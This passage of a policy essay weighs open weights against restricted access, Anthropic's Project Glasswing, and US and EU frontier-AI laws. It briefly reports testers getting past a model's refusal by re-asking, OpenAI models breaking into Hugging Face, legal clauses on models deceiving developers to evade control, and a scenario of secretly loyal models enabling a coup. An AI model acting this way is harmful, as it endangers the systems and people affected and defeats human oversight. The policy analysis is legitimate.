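Howard argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used to cause harm. If a regulator insists on safe models, companies can comply only by keeping the full model to themselves and offering the public a restricted service, such as a chat window. People inside the companies would then have far more power than anyone outside. As AI became more capable, outsiders would try harder to get the full version, whether by stealing the weights, bribing someone for them, or spending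 the roughly $100 million that Howard thought it cost to train a model. He concluded that the rules would fail to stop powerful models from spreading but would help large companies stay ahead of honest competitors. A licensing board might also become "the most powerful group in the world", which would give companies a strong reason to try to capture it.

Instead, he wanted governments to regulate how people use AI. People would be liable for harm they caused with a model, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass safety checks. He thought "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

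Howard's worry about unequal access has held up well, since developers now keep their least restricted models for themselves and selected customers. The damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against his claim about development, because OpenAI was still testing the model that did most of it. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but a rule on that use would have to apply inside the developer's own laboratory, which he wanted to avoid. Training also costs several times more than he assumed, so fewer outsiders can afford to train their own model. That makes control less futile than he expected, but it also makes the concentration he feared more likely.

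### What open weights offer and what they give up

Howard proposed giving everyone the full model instead. He argued that most people aren't criminals and that experts everywhere could use it to find and counter threats. The July break-in gives his argument some support. In an opinion piece for The Wire, the Indian entrepreneur Pravin Kaushal points out that Hugging Face defended itself with an open model. He adds that Anthropic routes much defensive security work from its safeguarded model to a weaker one, because the safeguarded model's filters can't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers.

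Britain's AI Security Institute describes other advantages of open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to a supplier, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, also requires the weights. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains in *Gaslighting Openness* (2026) that influential people leave out such benefits and treat access itself as irresponsible.

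But publication permanently removes most of the safeguards that a developer can use on its own service. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they survive publication, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often remove them with further training. Sometimes retraining isn't necessary. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the institute's testers got past the refusal by asking again. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

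A developer can also weaken a dangerous ability before publishing a model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. This is more promising than having the model refuse, because users can't get help that the model is unable to give. But anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in, so how long the protection lasts depends on how hard that is.

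### How far open models lag

Open models are months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, publishing them would be fairly safe and would do little to reduce the leading companies' power. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag in general ability at four months for early 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long particular open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

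| | Date | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

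The lag in cybersecurity seems somewhat longer. By the institute's own measure, it had shrunk from between 6 and 10 months for models released in most of 2025. The two cybersecurity estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October. The general figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers train on the public questions or similar ones.

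A lag of a few months between Anthropic's Mythos and open models can be enough time to fix a dangerous flaw, and AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that open models have come close enough to make arguments about restricting Mythos pointless.

However, the time is only useful if defenders act. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. An open model can therefore be dangerous without matching frontier models if it produces attacks before people install the updates.

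### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to publish, and that several developers can each build one. All of them mean well, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer publishes is:

- 5% with one developer
- 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵)
- 64% with twenty (1 − 0.95²⁰).

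The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Even if the others judged the danger correctly, their caution makes no difference once the weights are public.

Competition could make this worse. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI risk, explains that a developer that hurries may take most of the gains while bearing only a small part of the risk. The developer may also release a model because it expects a less careful rival to do so first. If such pressure raised the chance of a mistake from 5% to 8% for each of twenty developers, the chance of at least one mistaken release would be 81%.

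This argument for having as few developers as possible depends on several assumptions. One is that developers make mistakes independently, but real developers don't, because they hire similar people and run similar tests. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a flaw in everyone's tests misleads all the developers at once, and each has a further 1% chance of making its own mistake. Each developer still has about a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one mistaken release is now 9% with five developers and 21% with twenty.

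The calculation also assumes that every release is final and that the mistake is releasing the model. Releases of open weights are final, but a developer that offers a model through its website can withdraw it when outsiders find a problem. And if a flaw-finding model would help defenders more than attackers, the mistake would be withholding it. If a sole developer withheld it, every hospital would go without the tool, but with five developers, hospitals could probably get it from another one.

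Finally, the calculation counts mistakes but not how many people each one affects. When ten hospitals switch to a single model, as in the earlier example, the average number of failures stays the same, but all ten fail together. A sole developer's mistake can likewise affect all its customers at once, so having several developers is safer for this kind of harm. But if the mistake is publishing a model that helps people make a pandemic virus, every hospital is in danger no matter who published it, so having more developers increases the danger.

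Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that members of such a group should defer to its collective judgment, for example by voting. The table compares some rules for five developers, assuming that each also has a 5% chance of wrongly withholding a model that would do more good than harm.

| Who decides | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
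| A sole developer | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five may release | 23% | Almost none |
| A majority of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five must agree to release | Almost none | 23% |

A majority vote is much safer than a sole developer in both respects. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to stop developers from releasing dangerous models on their own, but not to have only one developer. People who fear misuse and people who fear concentrated power could both support a rule requiring several independent bodies to decide on releases.

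A vote would be less reliable in practice than in the table. It can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, so in the earlier example with the flawed tests, a majority would still be wrong at least 4% of the time. American companies that agreed among themselves to hold back products might also break competition law, and a Chinese developer could ignore the result.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic closely resembles the imagined company with the flaw-finding model. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The purpose, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026), was to give the software industry time to prepare.

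Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names the launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of it and $4 million for groups that work on open-source security. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

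Anthropic chose the partners, but within weeks the White House objected to its plan to add about 70 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Meanwhile, government agencies that wanted Mythos had to negotiate with a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

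On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, over twice as many as the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had worked closely with the government beforehand, so officials had presumably become less worried. It also says the criteria for each new member included meeting security requirements and maintaining software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

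People without access complained early. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said in April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He had a point, because JPMorganChase could search its systems for flaws with the best tool available, while most of the European banks that compete with it could not. Kaushal makes a similar complaint about medicine. The public version of Anthropic's model diverts many biology requests to a weaker one, so people working to cure disease have to apply for access to the best model.

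Anthropic's criteria were a sensible way to reduce harm. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, hospitals without access to Mythos become safer once they install the update. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have given attackers the same tool before anyone had fixed the flaws. But the criteria favour organisations whose software many others use. They do little for a hospital with its own unusual software, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need such tools.

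A good reason for delay doesn't settle who should draw up the list. Access could also depend on an organisation's nationality, not only on the quality of its defences. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the June directive on foreign access, the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. The US government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that ENISA got the model in September, after negotiations, and by then already had OpenAI's latest models. Having a second supplier made the agency less dependent on Anthropic's decision.

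Access is now wider. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the current version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The price of the restricted model has also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). An application process is fairer than an invitation list because an organisation doesn't have to know the right people, but Anthropic still sets the criteria and decides who meets them.

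### Do developers promote safety rules to exclude rivals?

Some critics think companies such as Anthropic warn about danger to get rules that keep competitors out. This would be regulatory capture, and the incentive exists. A company with billions in revenue can pay for tests and lawyers that a start-up can't afford, and legislators depend on the leading developers for much of what they know about the most capable models.

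Critics also suspect that official approval would protect the companies from scrutiny. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, wrote in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that licensing or certification would help technology companies keep their products secret without making them safer. He compared such schemes with the certification of an American peanut company whose managers retested contaminated peanuts until they got a negative result. Kaushal adds that rules written for frontier developers can become purchasing standards elsewhere, so regulators in Washington and Sacramento may decide which products a hospital in Kochi can buy.

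The evidence for a deliberate plan is weaker. Kaushal, a critic of Anthropic's approach, acknowledges that California's SB 53 covered only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which makes it an unlikely way to exclude small ones. Dobbe accuses OpenAI of asking for regulation in public while quietly lobbying against it. If he is right, OpenAI was insincere, but it can't have expected the rules it lobbied against to protect it from competition.

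Anthropic's behaviour is mixed too. It gave Mythos to Google, one of its main rivals, although Google also supplies it with computing power. Its warnings about hacking were justified. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The government then cited that danger when it restricted Anthropic's own models in June. But Anthropic also told METR to redact evidence about its research because publishing it might help competitors, so it does weigh its commercial position when deciding what outsiders may know.

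Kaushal doesn't think there is any bad faith, and suggests judging a regulation "by who ends up paying". For example, Anthropic could easily comply with a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because it already controls access to its models, but no developer that publishes its weights could comply. The rule might be justified for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but it would still remove some of Anthropic's competitors. Legislators can limit this side effect by applying the rule only to models that independent tests show to be dangerous, rather than to every model above a certain size.

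### Asawa and Gonzalez's proposal

In June 2026 the academic researchers Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez argued in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that the debate offers a false choice. They describe one camp that wants to restrict frontier models because criminals and hostile states could misuse them. The other camp sees safety warnings as a way for a few companies to gain control, and wants open models to compete with those companies. Asawa and Gonzalez think both fears are legitimate and neither remedy is good enough. They argue that publishing weights doesn't even guarantee competition, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model and give it away.

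Asawa and Gonzalez propose new non-profit institutions to do frontier AI research. Governments, companies and philanthropists would fund them permanently. The institutions would train researchers, advise policymakers and share what they learned, but they wouldn't have to publish model weights or developers' most valuable secrets. Trusted researchers could also get secure access to the insides of companies' models, under rules that the companies didn't write. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that existing evaluators can't do this work properly because developers decide what the evaluators may see and how much they may publish.

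They compare this arrangement with patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions, and with medicine, where a company develops a drug but isn't the only one to judge whether it is safe. They also mention nuclear weapons. The public didn't need full instructions for building a bomb, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn about the consequences and challenge government policy.

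METR's reviews showed that outsiders often learn about a danger late and with the company's permission, and the proposal would help with this. It would also make capture harder, since legislators would have someone else to ask. But Asawa and Gonzalez offer only a sketch, and money is an obvious difficulty. They acknowledge that some frontier developers began with similar public aims and changed because they needed so much capital. Permanent funding is meant to prevent this, but a government can still cut the budget, and a company that pays for an institution may expect something in return.

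An institution that trained its own frontier models would also be one more developer that could make a mistake. In the earlier calculation, going from five developers to six raises the chance of a mistaken release from 23% to 26%. Independent expertise might justify the added risk, and the institution could avoid most of that risk by studying other developers' models instead.

Asawa and Gonzalez are right that secrecy and open release aren't the only options for sharing knowledge, testing models or choosing who gets access. A developer must still either publish a model's weights or withhold them, but it can choose when to publish. A government could let a company restrict a dangerous model for a fixed period while defenders fix the flaws it finds, and require independent approval for any extension. This would work much better for a model that finds software flaws than for one that helps make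 biological viruses, because people can fix software in months but can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities that quickly.

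## How the definition shapes laws and public priorities

A law could regulate who decides how a model is restricted, for example by requiring a company to get independent approval before extending its restrictions. Legislators have mostly regulated other things. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. The press calls all of them AI legislation, although a law on biased hiring software has little in common with a law on bioweapons.

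The primer advises lawmakers to decide which harm they want to prevent before choosing a remedy. It sorts harms into six groups: misinformation, bias, invasions of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. Concentrated power isn't on the list, which the primer doesn't claim is complete, but it appears later as one of seven factors to weigh when designing any AI law. A legislator who followed this approach would check whether a law on bioweapons left too much power with a few companies, but would be unlikely to propose a law specifically to limit those companies' power.

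### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

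- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks that California's law focuses on with more immediate risks that it leaves aside, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

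A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Developers may not punish employees who assess these risks if they warn the authorities about them.

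SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and California's attorney general can now sue those that don't. This partly addresses the complaint from critics of OpenAI's safety policy that the company could avoid everything in it. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The governor signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. But it sets a shorter deadline than California does for reporting incidents, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large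 developers, to run the scheme.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader definition. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

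| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | The same | Four named risks, with no figure |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

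For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### What the thresholds leave out

SB 53 may not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in met those conditions.

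A coup might not count as a catastrophic risk either, even if thousands of people died. In Forethought's scenario, an AI developer's chief executive takes over a country with models that are secretly loyal to him. The models don't evade the developer's control, because they do what he wants. The law would apply if they helped to make one of the listed weapons or killed people without meaningful human oversight, but he could avoid both conditions by arming machines with ordinary guns and supervising them. California and New York both exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", which could cover a president who installs obedient AI throughout the government. That exclusion would also cover the two uses of Claude that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, if they were lawful.

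The legislators drew the line where they did because a state can't easily regulate the armed forces and a vague threshold would have led to years of litigation. A threshold based on deaths and dollar losses lets a developer know roughly what it has to prevent.

The New York law comes a little closer to addressing who is in charge. Large developers must file an ownership statement. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, while those listed on a stock exchange need to name only owners of at least 50%, and many listed companies have none. This difference matters less than it seems, because federal securities law already makes shareholders identify themselves when they pass 5% of a listed company. Knowing who owns a developer helps outsiders work out whose interests its decisions serve, but doesn't let them influence those decisions.

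Only the European code mentions concentration of power, which it lists in an appendix among examples of further risks that signatories should consider. Each company decides whether its model poses such a risk, and so judges whether its own power is excessive. The Commission can question that judgment, which gives the mention some force. But none of these laws lets the member of parliament contest the choice of customers for the flaw-finding model.

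Congress may soon adopt California's approach. The law firm Haug Partners describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and carry out plans for managing catastrophic risk before they deploy new models.

### The order of June 2

Until Congress acts, federal policy on frontier models relies mainly on voluntary measures. President Trump signed one, an executive order, on June 2, 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier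 models".

A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps select.

Trump's order also told agencies to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A new clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. For the hospital's network defender, access to these tools could be more useful than anything in SB 53, because she could use them rather than just read about their risks.

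People disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. In the order, Trump says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme only "voluntary in form", and the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports a fear that it will later become compulsory. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. A developer thinking of declining a review now knows that the government has other ways to block a release.

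The member of parliament would gain very little. Under the order, officials join the executives in choosing who gets a model early, and nobody outside can read the standard they use. Keeping the standard secret helps prevent developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, but it also means that an organisation left off the list can't tell whether officials applied the standard fairly.

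### The Joint Commitment

The second measure followed a summer of AI security failures. On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The others were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the document, in which each company promises four "layers":

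1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives the reports.

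Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He suggested, however, that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

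Signatories and supporters of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI disagree about what it is. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

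The accord's best defence may be that it addresses a failure that had just come to light at OpenAI, where managers had put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings about monitoring. Under the accord, an internal team could take such a warning to directors who don't run the schedule. Companies can also start at once, whereas Congress has been at an impasse.

The critics are sceptical of relying on the companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that he thinks drives unsafe decisions. Rugaber and colleagues add that some of the companies' promises repeated earlier ones or covered things they were already doing.

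A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Oregon and Virginia are suing over Grok partly because they say its makers misled people about its safeguards. A company that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one could face a similar claim. If it had promised only "robust" controls, it would be much harder to prove that it broke its promise.

The accord leaves decisions with the people who already make them. The auditor reports to the board, and the accord doesn't let anyone outside the company stop a release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further and argues that the law should require governments to test the most advanced models before release. That would give outsiders the power to decide whether a model is dangerous, but not which customers the company serves.

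### Remedies aimed at power

People who start from concentrated power reach for different tools, most of them older than AI.

Antitrust law is the most obvious legal remedy when a few companies make the decisions. In the United States it forbids a company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, and it lets the government challenge mergers that would reduce competition. With more competition, a voter refused by one model could try another. But antitrust law doesn't forbid a company to be large. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company that isn't trying to monopolise a market has generally been free to choose its customers. Antitrust law also doesn't prevent ten developers from independently adopting the same rules.

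A government can instead pay for computers that researchers outside the companies can use. SB 53 includes a plan for one such system, CalCompute, alongside its rules on catastrophic risk. A group of 14 people, including academics, technical experts, union representatives and advocates for consumers or the public, would design it. The plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute would probably be too small to train a frontier model, but academics could use it to check companies' claims. Someone would still have to decide who gets time on it, and under the law the group would recommend a process for that.

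Liability lets injured people sue a company. After the Hugging Face break-in, a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, Duball reports. The threat of such suits can make a company more careful, and a judge can force it to produce documents it would not otherwise publish. But a lawsuit requires an injured claimant, and *Mapping AI Policy* points out that people who each suffer a small harm seldom sue, even when the total harm is large. The RAISE Act creates no right for individuals to sue, and only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties.

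Independent audits can show outsiders what a company is doing. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) appeared two days after the White House accord. Meta created and funds the board to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts but not its policy advice. The board still has more authority over Meta than METR has over Anthropic. An auditor with similar powers could reverse an AI company's refusal to serve a particular hospital, but the company would keep control of its general criteria for refusing service.

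The last remedy is to give the public a say before the company decides. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. This shows that ordinary people can help write such rules. But Anthropic chose the question and the method, and could have ignored the results. A parliament could prevent that by making the public's decision binding. It would then have to decide who gets to vote, because a vote of Americans gives a hospital in Britain no say.

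The table compares these remedies with those that follow from the other meanings of "unsafe". I split the first meaning in two because lawmakers treat harmful content and catastrophic risks very differently.

| Meaning of "unsafe" | What the law regulates | Instrument | Enforcer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces harmful content | Images, and chatbots' conversations with users | Bans, removal of images, age checks, rules for chatbots | Regulators such as Ofcom, state attorneys general, people who sue | Dangers that haven't yet hurt anybody |
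| The model could help cause a catastrophe, or cause one itself | The most capable models and their developers | Published frameworks, incident reports, tests | California's and New York's attorneys general, the European Commission | Smaller harms, and harm from withholding a model |
| The model censors or slants its answers | Models that federal agencies buy | The "woke AI" order and contract clauses | The agency that buys the model | What the same model tells everybody else |
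| A few companies decide for everyone | Market power, and who can check or contest a decision | Antitrust, public computing, liability, audits, public representation | Competition authorities and courts, with nobody in charge of the whole | Dangerous models that spread more widely, and the state's own power |

### Forty partners

Suppose a developer gives its strongest model to forty partners, which it chooses by secret criteria, and turns away everyone else. Nobody is hurt in the following year.

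No harmful material has appeared, so there is nothing to investigate under the laws on content. The rules on slant apply only if a federal agency is among the forty, and even then they cover only the model's answers.

SB 53 applies because making a model available to a third party for use counts as deploying it. The developer must therefore publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and states any general conditions on use. It needn't name the partners or explain how it chose them. If the programme's main purpose is to evaluate the model, it doesn't count as deployment and the developer needn't publish the report. New York's definition of deployment has the same exception. Whether the EU's rules apply depends partly on whether the developer offers the model in Europe, so turning away every European applicant might put the model outside those rules.

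The federal measures wouldn't constrain the developer much. It could invite officials to help pick the forty partners, and its auditor could confirm that its security controls worked. An excluded company could try an antitrust claim, but would probably lose unless the developer was using its choice of partners to build or protect a monopoly. A court would dismiss most other claims because the plaintiffs could not show an injury.

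The developer can obey every law in the table and still do what the member of parliament objects to. Someone who thinks "unsafe" means likely to cause harm may find this reassuring, since the year went well. The member of parliament thinks it went well partly through luck and partly through the executives' good judgment, and that people outside the company had no control over either.

In a variation on this case, criminals use a different model to break into the unusual patient-record system of a hospital that the developer turned away. The developer's model would have found the flaw. SB 53 counts only harm to which a model materially contributes, so this break-in doesn't count, even if patients die. In this case, the hospital's network defender and the member of parliament would both want a right to apply for access, reasons for a refusal, and an independent appeal. A legislature could write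 that rule without deciding whether the problem was the danger or the developer's power over others.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Definitions of "unsafe" may shape laws partly by changing what the public worries about. Critics of using the word to mean catastrophic risk often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. This is a claim about framing, which means describing a problem in a way that makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others.

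Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They showed different groups news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

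Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. With so many participants, even a fairly small distraction effect should have shown up, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim.

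Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence about politics. Reading a few headlines differs from hearing the same warning for years. People can also become more worried about one thing without becoming less worried about another, but a legislative committee with time for only ten hearings has to drop one to add another. The critics' claim is more plausible for hearings, budgets and staff, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure, than for people's feelings.

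The evidence for the critics' view is mixed. California enacted SB 53 and its law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other in 2025. Nearly every American state has banned sexual deepfakes, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, and more than half have laws on deceptive AI material in election campaigns. Fear of catastrophe evidently didn't stop legislators from acting on smaller harms. But specialised bodies dropped subjects when they narrowed their focus. Britain's institute stopped working on bias when it became a security institute, and the 2026 international review left out bias and privacy. Unlike a legislature, a small body with a fixed staff may have to choose between subjects.

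The best-known experiment on whether the description of a problem changes the remedy people want is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report on crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a "beast" and others that it was a "virus", with the same statistics. Readers of the "beast" version were about 18 percentage points more likely to propose tougher enforcement over social reform. The metaphor made no difference in a 2014 follow-up by Gerard Steen and colleagues, so a single word may influence people much less than the first experiment suggested.

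Neither set of experiments shows how people respond when they hear that a few companies decide for everyone. Opinion polls are not much help either. In the polls that Austin cites, some of the Americans who favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre building may have feared extinction, while others may have feared the companies or a higher electricity bill. The overall figure combines all of these people.

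### Choosing the problem to fit the remedy

Policy preferences may also shape the definition. Someone who already wants more or less regulation can choose the meaning of "unsafe" that supports their position.

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that how serious people think a problem is can depend on whether they like the proposed solution. They showed Americans a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise as much as the statement predicted. When it was free-market innovation, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers, but in a similar experiment, supporters of gun control played down violent burglaries when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Each experiment had fewer than 200 participants, so the exact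 percentages are unreliable.

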